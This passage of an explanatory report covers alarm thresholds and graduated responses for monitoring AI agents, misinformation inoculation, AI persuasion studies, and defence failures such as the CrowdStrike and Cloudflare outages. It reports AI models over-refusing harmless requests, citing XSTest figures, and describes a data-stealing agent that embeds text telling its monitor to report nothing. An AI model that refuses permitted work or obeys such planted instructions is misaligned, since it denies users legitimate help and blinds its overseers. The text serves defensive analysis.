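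| Reader | False headlines rejected | True headlines rejected | Discrimination | Suspicion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 50 | 16 | 1 | −0.5 |
| After, if only more suspicious | 84 | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After, if more discerning | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 |

Both trained readers reject 84 false headlines, so the training would look successful in both cases if a test counted only those. Suspicion also rises in both cases, so a rise in suspicion doesn't by itself show that training failed. The training in the second row failed because discrimination didn't improve.

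The difference matters more outside the laboratory, where most news is true. If 50 of every 1,000 headlines are false, the untrained reader misjudges about 177 of the 1,000. The merely suspicious reader misjudges about 483, nearly all of them true.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied this kind of analysis to five published papers on *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19. One was *Good News about Bad News*, which had reported an effect of 0.60 on how players rated headlines. The reanalysis measured the chance that a player would rate a random true headline as more reliable than a random false one. That chance was 73% before the game and 75% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An index of suspicion that runs from −1 to 1 rose from 0.07 to 0.24.

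Most of the other experiments on *Bad News* followed the same pattern. In the largest, with 13,564 players, discrimination did improve slightly, from 88% to 91%. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham discount this because the true headlines reported famous events, while the experimenters had made up the false ones. In one experiment on the COVID-19 game, discrimination rose from 86% to 89%, but it also rose by two percentage points in the control group.

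Defenders of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them more suspicious overall.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to spot, pooling them wouldn't remove it. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* is larger, covering 40 studies and 85,373 people, but it assesses only how credible participants found misleading content and how likely they were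 to share it, and both measures would also improve if people just became more suspicious in general.

The critics have since retested the game in *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025). In an earlier experiment, 1,002 people in India had become clearly better at telling true news from false (d = 0.45). But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the improvement may have come from an easier second set. Seabrooke and colleagues varied which set came first for 150 Indian participants and found no significant change in discrimination or suspicion. Their sample was too small to rule out a minor benefit. They also list an experiment with 882 players in which discrimination improved slightly (d = 0.19) and suspicion fell.

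The evidence that the game alone improves judgement is therefore weak, and any benefit is probably small. The videos have better support, but for the narrower skill of telling manipulative posts from neutral ones. The manipulative posts that Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues used weren't always false. Someone who can spot manipulation may still misjudge what is true, because a true headline can be full of outrage and a false one can be calm.

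### When the manipulator is an AI

That gap matters more when AI writes the message. A fraudster can ask a model for a polite, well-reasoned lie that uses none of the tricks the videos teach people to notice. A chatbot can also answer each person's objections, which a headline can't.

AI can clearly persuade people to some extent. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) cites findings from 2025 that AI-written messages can persuade people on policy issues, and that labelling the messages as AI-generated doesn't reduce their effect. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) bases its title, which is also its main result, on four studies. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. Afterwards, the researchers told the deceived participants about the deception and had the chatbot correct its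 false claims.

A simple warning seems to help people resist persuasion by a chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot set up to change their views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side.

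Without the warning, people moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale towards the chatbot's position. This figure is very uncertain, and some of the movement may not have been persuasion. The chatbot usually argued against a person's first answer, and extreme answers tend to become more moderate when people answer again. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is more reliable because the researchers assigned the warnings at random. The warning cut the movement by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. On the original scale, the reduction was about two points.

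Telling people which way the chatbot would argue added no detectable benefit. Perhaps a warning works better than a label because it reveals a motive, while a label only identifies who wrote the message.

This was only half of McGuire's treatment, since participants received no weakened argument or refutation. Orchinik and Rand measured people's views straight after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how long the protection lasts. Trust in generative AI didn't fall significantly, which is reassuring, but the experiment didn't test whether the warning would also make people resist a chatbot giving balanced, accurate advice. The dispute over general suspicion therefore applies here too.

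*AI Watchdog* says it is unclear whether inoculation that works on headlines and posts will also work in conversations with AI, where helpful and manipulative replies can alternate. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* proposes letting people experience AI's failures instead of only reading about them.

AI could also deliver the inoculation, by inventing weak arguments against a person's beliefs and helping the person answer them. Orchinik and Rand cite a 2024 study in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. This suggests AI can tailor a refutation well, but correcting a false belief is a different task from protecting a true one. An AI that can predict which arguments would sway someone could also use those arguments to manipulate them.

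### Protecting people who were never inoculated

A vaccine can protect unvaccinated people by breaking the chain of infection, an effect called herd immunity. Inoculation against misinformation might do the same if people who resisted a false claim didn't pass it on. *Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks* explores this in simulation and calls the extent of any such herd immunity a crucial open question. *IPSR Model* (2025) adapts epidemic equations to the same problem. Nobody appears to have demonstrated the effect outside simulations.

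A short calculation shows why it would be difficult. Suppose each person who believes a rumour would convince R others, and inoculation cuts a person's chance of being convinced by a fraction e. If a share v of people are inoculated, each believer convinces R(1 − ev) others. The rumour dies out only if this number is below one, which requires

v > (1 − 1/R) / e

With perfect inoculation, this is the same threshold as for Kephart's computers. But if R is 2 and inoculation only halves the chance of being convinced, everyone must be inoculated just to stop the rumour from growing. With any weaker inoculation, the rumour would grow even if everyone received it. A rumour that barely spreads is easier to stop. If R is 1.1 and e is 0.2, inoculating about 45% of people would be enough, provided they all remembered the lesson at the same time.

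The calculation also assumes that people catch false beliefs from one another. A network of automated accounts can keep repeating a claim even if nobody passes it on, and a chatbot can persuade a million people in separate private conversations. In these cases, protecting one person would not protect the others.

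## Deciding when to act and how strongly

People who learn to resist manipulation may start to distrust honest messages too. Automated defences run the same risk of false alarms on a much larger scale, and they often have to respond to a suspected threat within seconds.

### A thousand real alarms among a million false ones

Suppose AI agents take a billion actions in a day, and one in a million is harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful actions and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It catches 990 of the 1,000 harmful actions, but it also flags about a million harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a person needs five minutes to check an alarm, checking a day's alarms would take more than 10,000 people working eight hours each.

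A detector that caught every harmful action would add only ten real alarms, while cutting the false alarm rate by 90% would remove 900,000 false alarms.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows that when break-ins to a computer network are rare, even a detector with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Its example is an office whose computers log a million records a day, about 20 of them from two attempted break-ins. Even if a detector caught every break-in, its false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only 2% would be real. One person might have time to check the resulting 100 or so alarms a day, but Axelsson thought that by then nobody would care about them.

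Axelsson had no experiments on computer security staff to draw on, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. He also cites old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and less likely to react.

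Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would log more harmless activity while break-ins would probably not increase as quickly. AI agents could have the same effect by taking billions of harmless actions. But if AI also makes attacks much easier, the harmful share of activity could rise, and each alarm would be more likely to be real.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. The table shows the case where every check has the same error rates and an alarm goes off only if an action fails all of them.

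| Independent checks | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 980 | 1,000 | 49.5% |
| 3 | 970 | 1 | 99.9% |

With two checks, about 21 people could review the day's alarms. The second check can also be slower and use more resources than the first, since it examines only a million actions instead of a billion. But monitors often make the same mistakes, as the experiments with groups of language models showed. If a tenth of the first check's false alarms come from honest behaviour that also triggers the second, about 101,000 false alarms remain, and only about one alarm in 100 is real.

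### The threshold for action

Even an alarm that is probably false can be worth acting on. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, given everything the defenders know. If they respond, there is a probability of 1 − p that they disrupt something harmless, at a cost of C<sub>F</sub>. If they do nothing, there is a probability of p that they miss a threat, at a cost of C<sub>M</sub>. Responding has the lower expected cost when pC<sub>M</sub> is greater than (1 − p)C<sub>F</sub>, or

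p / (1 − p) > C<sub>F</sub> / C<sub>M</sub>

Defenders should act when the odds of a threat exceed the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss. Harm from a miss counts only if the response would have prevented it. For example, freezing an account saves no money if a thief has already emptied it.

In the example of a billion actions, the odds that a random action is harmful are 1 to 999,999. An alarm multiplies these odds by the detector's catch rate divided by its false alarm rate (0.99/0.001 = 990). One alarm therefore raises the odds to about 1 to 1,010, and a second independent alarm makes them nearly even.

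The same evidence can justify a cheap response but not an expensive one. Suppose a harmful action would cost $10,000. If pausing an honest agent for a minute costs $1, defenders should pause when the odds of harm exceed 1 to 10,000, so a single alarm is enough. If closing an honest customer's account costs $500, the odds must exceed 1 to 20, and defenders should wait for a second alarm.

The evolutionary medicine researcher Randolph Nesse uses this reasoning to explain why bodies so often overreact to harmless things. In Nesse (2018), *The smoke detector principle*, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing costs 100 calories and an attack costs 10,000, so the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 flights are unnecessary. (Nesse compares costs with the probability instead of the odds, because the animal pays for fleeing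 even when the lion is real, but the two rules agree.)

Louder noises are more likely to come from lions, so the overall share of false alarms is lower than 99%, but it can still be high. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse considers a defence in which one in ten possible signs of danger is real and a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. Even with the best possible threshold, 89% of responses are false alarms. Doubling the distance between the average signals from danger and from harmless events reduces this to 65%.

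The threshold for acting can be extremely low when the possible harm is catastrophic. Suppose a released pathogen would do a trillion dollars' worth of harm, and holding an honest order for DNA costs the customer $1,000. If holding an attacker's order would prevent the attack, the supplier should hold an order even when the chance that it comes from an attacker is one in a billion.

### When caution becomes too expensive

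Nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, so at these extremes the rule depends mostly on guesswork. Anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can use the rule to justify almost any response.

Each false alarm may also do more harm as false alarms become more common. One delayed order sets a laboratory back a day. If the supplier delays every order, the laboratory may switch to a company that doesn't screen, which leaves everyone less safe. Nesse gives the example of parking beside fire hydrants, which many towns ban although the chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a given day is less than one in 100,000. He suspects that towns might be safer if they charged for parking there and gave the money to the fire department.

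The response itself can be catastrophic. Cutting off a city's electricity could kill people who depend on medical equipment, so the severity of a possible attack on the grid isn't enough to justify a blackout.

The threshold rule also treats each decision as if it were the only one. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) models an animal that faces the same choice repeatedly. It uses energy at every step, gains more than it uses when it looks for food, and can breed once it has stored enough. It dies if it runs out of energy or looks for food while a predator is present. In this model, the animal should flee less readily where predators are common, the opposite of what the usual theory predicts, because fleeing uses up energy and the animal will have to look for food later among just as many predators.

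This result depends on the danger lasting. If the predators will soon leave, hiding until then makes sense. When Trimmer and colleagues added an unavoidable risk of death from other causes, the best strategy became more cautious as predators went from rare to fairly common, then bolder again as they became very common.

A hospital under cyberattack faces a similar choice. It can disconnect its network for a day, but if attacks come every day, it will have to treat patients while under attack. Paper records and offline backups act as reserves that let the hospital stay disconnected for longer.

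Biologists have also modelled how evolution might set the threshold in the immune system. In a 2017 model by Metcalf, Tate and Graham (abstract reprinted in The Evolution and Medicine Review), an animal can die from an infection that its immune system ignores or from an immune attack on its own tissue. The immune system should be more sensitive when infections are deadlier and less sensitive when attacks on the body are deadlier. It should also be less sensitive in longer-lived animals, other things being equal, and the best sensitivity can fall in old age.

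In *Optimal immune specificity at the intersection of host life history*, Downie, Mayer and colleagues (2021) extend this work to infection risks that change with age. They compare five breeding patterns. Animals that breed mostly late in life should have the least sensitive immune systems of the five if the risk of infection falls at maturity, and the most sensitive if it rises.

These models calculate what evolution would favour but leave out any response by the parasites. Human attackers who learn a threshold can try to stay just below it. The models still give a reason to doubt that one level of sensitivity would suit every institution, since even among animals the best level depends on which risks they face and when.

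### How the body holds back

The body has several ways to limit the damage from false alarms. It starts by deleting many T cells that react to its own tissue. But according to Karolinska Institutet, many microbes have come to resemble human cells, so deleting all of these T cells could leave the body vulnerable to them.

The Evolution and Medicine Review describes a possible defence against microbes that mimic the body, in which the immune system favours T cells that recognise molecules almost identical to the body's own. A microbe that evolved a closer resemblance, one mutation at a time, would then meet a stronger response at each step. Email filters do something similar when they flag a sender whose address differs from a familiar one by a single letter.

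A T cell that survives deletion needs both a matching antigen and a second signal before it acts. The Evolution and Medicine Review compares this to a radioactivity detector that uses two photocells to pick up faint flashes of light. Each photocell sometimes fires at random, so the detector counts a flash only when both fire together.

Regulatory T cells restrain self-reactive cells that have escaped deletion. According to POZ, they also shut down the immune response after it has dealt with an invader.

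Institutions already use rough counterparts of all four mechanisms, though mostly for decisions that people make.

| In the body | Institutional counterpart | Example in use |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting self-reactive cells | Testing a rule on harmless cases first | Antivirus companies test signatures on clean files |
| Requiring two signals | Second approval | Many banks require two employees to approve a large payment |
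| Regulatory T cells | Appeal to someone who can reverse the response | European Union law requires larger online platforms to let users contest account suspensions |
| Shutting down after an infection | Expiry date | In US federal courts, an emergency order made without notice to the other side lapses within 14 days unless extended |

Second approvals, appeals and expiry dates each have limits. Two bank employees who read the same forged invoice may both approve it, so the second should check something else, perhaps by phoning the supplier. An appeal that takes two weeks is little help to a business that needs its AI agent today. An expiry date works well for an account suspension but badly for a hold on a suspicious DNA order, since the DNA supplier would have to ship the order when the hold ran out.

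For automated defences against AI agents, some of these safeguards are still proposals, such as the testing and expiry dates in the 2026 design for an agent-native immune system.

### Responding by degrees

Many defences can vary in strength. Nesse argues in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that the body should strengthen a response such as fever until any further increase would do more harm than it prevents.

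In one of his examples, a defence of strength L does 0.05L of harm itself and leaves 1/(L + 0.1) of harm from the threat. The total harm is lowest when L is about 4.4. Setting the defence three units too low raises the total by 69%, compared with 14% for three units too high. When the right level is uncertain, the body should therefore respond a little too strongly. But a very high fever can cause seizures, and near that point it is safer to respond too weakly.

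Some responses that look excessive may be necessary. *Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19* points out that drugs altering the immune response have mostly been useless or harmful in sepsis and severe viral infections, apart from corticosteroids for adults with severe COVID-19. This suggests that harmful overreactions are rarer than doctors have supposed, although a drug can also fail because the patient receives it too late.

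Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, built a graduated response into a computer. Their program, pH ("process homeostasis"), compared every running program's system calls with a profile of that program's normal behaviour. Each abnormal call among a program's last 128 doubled the delay on its next calls, including normal ones. In the main tests, n recent anomalies delayed each call by 0.04 × 2<sup>n</sup> seconds.

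| Recent anomalies | Delay for each call |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.08 seconds |
| 4 | 0.64 seconds |
| 10 | 41 seconds |
| 15 | 22 minutes |
| 18 | 2.9 hours |

A program that did one odd thing would hardly slow down, while one that did many odd things in a row would almost stop. Somayaji and Forrest hoped this would make occasional false alarms harmless.

pH was tested on three attacks. Two targeted a remote login program, and delays alone didn't keep the attackers out. One attacker got in through a hidden password, though the connection was much slower. The other took full control of the computer but had to wait 0.64 seconds for each system call. pH stopped both attacks when it also refused to let a suspicious program start another program. That refusal did nothing against the third attack, on the email program sendmail, but the delays stopped it by growing to at least two hours. Neither response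 alone would have stopped all three attacks, though three staged attacks are a small test.

The researchers also ran pH on their own computers. Programs for logging in and sending email settled into a stable profile within a day or two and then raised few alarms. Clock and battery displays caused more trouble, because their behaviour changed when the user moved a window. The worst false alarms involved the program that controls the screen, because everything the user was doing depended on it and delaying it could freeze the whole session.

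A user could override pH by telling it to accept a program's behaviour. After enough scattered anomalies, pH would also accept the behaviour automatically, which Somayaji and Forrest called "tolerization". This kept false alarms from continuing forever, but attackers might be able to use it to make their own behaviour count as normal. Somayaji and Forrest reduced this risk by making pH slower to accept new behaviour once its profiles were stable. They also warned that an attacker could provoke harmless anomalies in a program so that pH would slow it down.

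Later products used related methods. According to Forrest and colleagues, HP sold a network defence that limited how quickly a computer could open new connections, which slows a spreading worm more than it slows an ordinary user. A Sana Security product blocked, rather than delayed, abnormal requests to change files.

### Slowing, isolating or shutting down

*Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) also lists stronger responses. A monitor could suspend, kill or restart a program, or isolate or shut down a whole computer. The table compares three main options for an AI agent or the system it runs on.

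| Response | How quickly it works | How easily defenders can reverse it | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | At once, but harm continues at a lower rate | Very easily, by removing the delay | Usually small, but large for urgent work |
| Isolating | At once for harm to outside systems, but harm inside can continue | Fairly easily, though missed messages and deadlines may cause problems | Moderate to large, since others lose its services |
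| Shutting down | At once for a program, longer if a machine must stop safely | Less easily, because restarting takes time and may lose unsaved work | Often the largest, unless a replacement is ready |

Slowing an agent down works best against attacks that need many steps. An agent that needs to try thousands of passwords will make much less progress if each attempt takes a minute. But an agent can transfer $1 million or delete a database in a single step, before the system has recorded any anomalies. The system could hold requests for actions like these until they pass another check, however normal the agent's behavior has seemed.

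Isolation is better when a threat is spreading or sending out stolen data. It can also preserve evidence that a shutdown might erase. It offers little protection if the harm occurs inside the isolated system, as when an agent corrupts the records of the hospital that owns it.

Shutting down a computer is easiest when another can take its place. Somayaji and colleagues warn that a network can sacrifice computers only if most of them are interchangeable. A small hospital may have only one records server, and shutting it down could do more harm than the attack.

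### Acting before a person approves

ALIGN's target of responding within 15 to 30 seconds leaves almost no time for a person to approve the response. Whether that matters depends on how fast the harm grows.

Suppose an alarm has an even chance of being real, a mistaken shutdown costs $10,000, and a person needs 30 minutes to decide correctly. Shutting down automatically costs $5,000 on average. If a real attack does $100 of harm a minute, waiting for the person costs $1,500 on average, so waiting is better. If the attack does $1,000 of harm a minute, waiting costs $15,000 on average, so the system should shut down automatically.

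A pause may be better than either. If a pause would stop the harm and costs an honest user $50 a minute, pausing for the 30 minutes has an expected cost of $750, given a 50% chance that the user is honest. The system can pause immediately, since that is cheap and reversible, and leave the more expensive decision to a person. This won't work for something that can't safely pause, such as a ventilator or a power grid.

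Faulty automatic defences have caused outages. Somayaji and Forrest noted in 2000 that commercial security products could already kill programs and block whole networks. Administrators couldn't use these features widely because they might cut off a legitimate user. So the products sent their alarms to people, who had to examine almost every one.

Sending every alarm to a person doesn't solve the problem either. If one alarm in 1,000 is real, a reviewer who dismisses them all without looking will be right 99.9% of the time but miss every real threat. Human approval is more useful when automatic checks have already removed most false alarms and the reviewer has time to examine the rest.

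An automatic defence tuned only to catch threats can harm the system it protects. Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki (2025), in *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness*, corrupted some of the data used to train an AI system to read handwritten digits. The system could quarantine examples based on its confidence and adjust the threshold as it learned. An overly aggressive version quarantined all the corrupted data but performed worse as a result.

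A filter that quarantined every training example would catch all the sabotage, but the system would learn nothing. A threshold based on confidence is especially risky early in training, when the system has low confidence in legitimate examples too. If it rejects those, it may never get enough data to become more confident. Tests of an automatic defence should therefore measure how well the protected system still works, as well as how many attacks the defence stops.

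Defenders also need to decide in advance what happens if no one reviews an automatic pause. If it ends after an hour, an attacker can strike at night and wait for it to end, but if it continues indefinitely, a false alarm on a Friday evening could stop a business until Monday. The threshold rule can help here too. A pause on an agent that schedules meetings could end automatically, while a hold on a request to delete a hospital's only backup should last until someone has checked it.

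## When a defence harms what it protects

A defence can do damage in more ways than by raising false alarms. Immune systems harm the body in at least four ways, and each has a counterpart in defences that people have built.

| Failure | What sets it off | In the body | In a built defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoimmunity | The body's own healthy parts | In type 1 diabetes, T cells destroy the cells that make insulin | A security update crashes the computers it protects |
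| Overreaction | A real threat | In avian influenza, a runaway release of cytokines adds to the deaths | A program released to stop a worm overloads networks |
| Allergy | Something harmless from outside | Pollen sets off sneezing and swelling | An AI model refuses a harmless request |
| Takeover | An attacker that exploits the defence | HIV infects helper T cells and uses them to make more virus | A worm gets into computers through their firewall |

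These failures need different remedies. For example, making a detector less sensitive reduces allergic reactions but won't fix a security hole in the detector.

### The update that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors company computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect every program that starts and block malicious ones. Windows can close an ordinary program that fails and keep running, but a failure in the kernel usually stops the whole computer.

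CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the software went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike released files describing new kinds of attack without these stages because it wanted them to arrive quickly.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a miscount. In February 2024, the company added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels programs use to exchange data. Its definition listed 21 pieces of information about each event, but the software supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the test files and the first few files sent to customers accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon never had to read a 21st value.

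On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file that did look for something specific in the 21st position. The program that checks such files before release was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values, so it approved the file. Falcon then tried to read a value that didn't exist, and the computer crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had already crashed needed manual repair. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs three days later, and after ten days about 99% of its Windows installations were back online, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation.

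Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's faulty update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers. It still caused widespread disruption, including thousands of cancelled flights, because many organisations that run critical services use CrowdStrike.

Since then, CrowdStrike has tested every field with specific values, made Falcon check that a value exists before reading it, and begun releasing threat files in stages. It also gives customers more control over when they receive the files.

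The comparison with autoimmunity is loose here, because Falcon didn't misidentify a healthy computer as a threat. An April 2010 update from its competitor McAfee is a closer match. It misidentified a normal part of Windows XP as a virus and removed it, which left many computers restarting repeatedly.

### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its systems scores every request by how likely it is to come from a bot, and website owners can block requests with bad scores. Bots change tactics quickly, so every few minutes Cloudflare sends its whole network a new file listing the traits the scoring model uses.

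On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds this file began to list many traits twice. The file normally held about 60 traits, but now it held more than the 200 that the software could load. This crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots turned away many real people.

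The staff at first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again. In fact, they had updated only part of the database, so each new file could be good or bad. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down by coincidence. An automatic defence might also have classified these failures as an attack and started to block legitimate traffic.

Engineers installed a good file at 14:30 UTC, and all services were working by 17:06. Cloudflare (2025) dates the start of the failure to 11:20, which makes the main disruption about three hours long. *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan Cloudflare published a month later, gives the length as two hours and ten minutes.

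The second outage came on 5 December, during an urgent response to a real threat. That week, the developers of React, a popular tool for building websites, had disclosed a flaw that let strangers run their own code on other people's servers. According to TechInformed, they rated it 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale.

To protect its customers, Cloudflare began gradually increasing how much of each request its firewall inspects, from 128 kilobytes to a megabyte. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers switched it off using a system that reaches every server within seconds. Switching off the tool exposed a coding error that had gone unnoticed for years (Cloudflare, 2025). Websites behind 28% of the traffic Cloudflare handles failed for about 25 minutes.

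The engineers had followed the standard procedure for a kill switch, a control that quickly disables a misbehaving rule. But nobody had used the kill switch on this type of rule before. Designers of AI monitors often rely on a similar control to stop an agent. That control needs the same testing as the rest of the defence, including on cases that seem unlikely.

After the November outage, Cloudflare promised changes to stop a single bad update from causing failures everywhere, and it had finished them by May 2026. Most configuration changes now spread gradually, and the system reverses them if it detects problems. A server that can't read a new file keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare's engineers rely on its network for their work, so more than 200 of them practised repairing an outage without their usual tools.

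If no good file is available, the bot detector will let traffic through without scoring it. This keeps websites online, but an attacker who can break the detector can get past it. Cloudflare made this choice separately for each service, which seems right. A shop may accept a few bots to avoid losing all its customers, but it would be worse for a login system to stop checking passwords than to stop working.

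The December outage is an awkward example of overreaction, because the harm came from a side effect and we can't tell how many websites attackers would have broken into if Cloudflare had moved more slowly. A clearer example is Welchia, a worm released in August 2003 to fight another worm, Blaster. It broke into Windows computers, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. But its search for more computers to repair produced so much traffic that it overloaded networks and disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks. Kephart's proposed kill signal would also have spread from computer to computer, though only to the neighbours of infected ones.

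### Privilege, speed and uniformity

All three outages combined deep access, fast distribution and identical software, but in different proportions.

| Outage | Privilege | Speed | Uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Falcon ran in the Windows kernel, so its error stopped the whole computer | The file reached millions of computers within 78 minutes | Every affected computer had the same fault |
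| Cloudflare, November 2025 | All traffic passed through the software that loaded the file | A new file went out every few minutes | All servers received the same file |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | The faulty rule handled live traffic | The change reached all servers within seconds | Only the older software failed, and only with certain rules |

Each of these properties also makes the defence more effective. Falcon needs deep access to stop malware that starts early, fast updates to keep up with attackers, and wide coverage to avoid leaving anyone exposed. Removing all three would prevent these outages but make the defence of little use.

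Cloudflare benefited from variety by accident, because it was still moving customers from its older traffic software to a newer version. The newer version crashed in November and the older one in December, but each time the other kept traffic flowing.

Staged release is the most obvious remedy, but it delays protection for most users. Suppose a security company protects 8.5 million computers, and one update in 1,000 is bad enough to crash them all. If the company first tries each update on 1% of the computers for an hour, it prevents about 8.4 million crashes every 1,000 updates, or an average of 8,400 per update. The delay is worthwhile unless attackers would use that hour to damage more than about 8,400 computers on average, assuming a crash and a break-in are equally harmful. A break-in is often worse, so the limit may be lower, but few attacks spread fast enough to reach it. For those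 few, the company could shorten the trial to several minutes. Even a trial that short might have been enough in July 2024, because affected computers crashed soon after receiving the file.

### When the attacker takes over

A defence's privileges become more dangerous when an attacker gains control of it. HIV enters helper T cells by binding to molecules on their surface, and it multiplies best in active cells. As helper T cells die, the body becomes vulnerable to infections it would normally defeat.

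The Witty worm of March 2004 did something similar to computers. It exploited a flaw in firewalls and other products made by Internet Security Systems, so it could infect only computers that ran them. The owners of those computers had taken more care over security than most people. *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, by Colleen Shannon and David Moore, found that the worm appeared a day after the flaw became public and infected about 12,000 computers in 45 minutes. It then overwrote random parts of their disks.

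An AI monitor gives attackers another way into a system, because it has to read what the monitored agent writes. An agent that is stealing data could include a sentence in its messages telling the monitor to report nothing unusual. If the monitor obeys, its owner is probably worse off than with no monitor, since the lack of alerts looks like evidence of safety. Limiting what a monitor can do reduces the damage if an attacker takes it over. A monitor that can only pause an agent is less useful to an attacker than one that can also change the agent's instructions or read every file in the company.

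### Honest students accused of using AI

Many schools and universities use software that estimates whether a student's essay came from an AI model. Its mistakes can harm the students those schools exist to teach.

Early AI-text detectors were poor. In OpenAI's own tests, the one it released in January 2023 caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The company withdrew it six months later because of its low accuracy.

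In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of them as AI-written, although they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Most of the detectors measured how predictable each word was, and people with a smaller English vocabulary tend to write more predictably. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the exam essays, the share flagged fell to about 12%, which means an honest student could avoid suspicion by using AI.

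Newer detectors can be much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, compared three commercial detectors and one openly available one. The best, Pangram, had miss rates and false alarm rates close to zero on all but the shortest passages, while the openly available detector did far worse. The test used material such as news articles, reviews and CVs, so it is only indirect evidence about coursework by students writing in a second language. But it shows that the high error rates of 2023 weren't permanent.

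Even a low false alarm rate produces many wrongful accusations when a detector checks many papers. In August 2023, Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI-writing detector. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. Turnitin claimed a false alarm rate below 1%, but a rate of 1% could have wrongly flagged about 750 of those papers.

The harm an error does depends on how the teacher uses the score. An honest student loses a few minutes if the teacher takes it as a reason to look at earlier drafts, but could lose a degree if the teacher treats it as proof. It is hard for a student to prove that nobody else wrote an essay.

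### AI models that refuse harmless requests

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and the models sometimes refuse harmless ones that look similar. Of these cases, this one is the most like an allergy. The immune system of someone with hay fever reacts to pollen as it might to a parasite, and a model may refuse a request because it contains the word "kill" when a programmer only wants to stop a program.

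Paul Röttger and colleagues built *XSTest* (2023) to measure this. It contains 250 safe questions with alarming words or themes, including how to kill a process in the programming language Python. Meta's Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, refused 38% of them outright. Without those instructions it refused 14%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 refused about 6%. These models are now old, but the results show how much refusal rates can vary between models of the same period, and even between two settings of one model.

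Developers have since reduced the problem without giving up protection. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. An early version resisted thousands of hours of attacks by human testers but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In automated tests, a later version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of real traffic, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That increase is small, but at a billion requests it would mean 3.8 million more refusals.

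Most refusals do little harm, since a programmer can rephrase the question. They do more harm when the user is a defender, like the Hugging Face staff who had to switch to an openly published model to analyse the July 2026 intrusion. A malicious user could switch too, so an unnecessary refusal may stop only honest users.

### A limit on everyone's papers

arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers before peer review, and volunteer moderators check what they submit. Since 1 October 2026, each person has been able to submit only two papers a month and have three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect from authors who use advanced AI.

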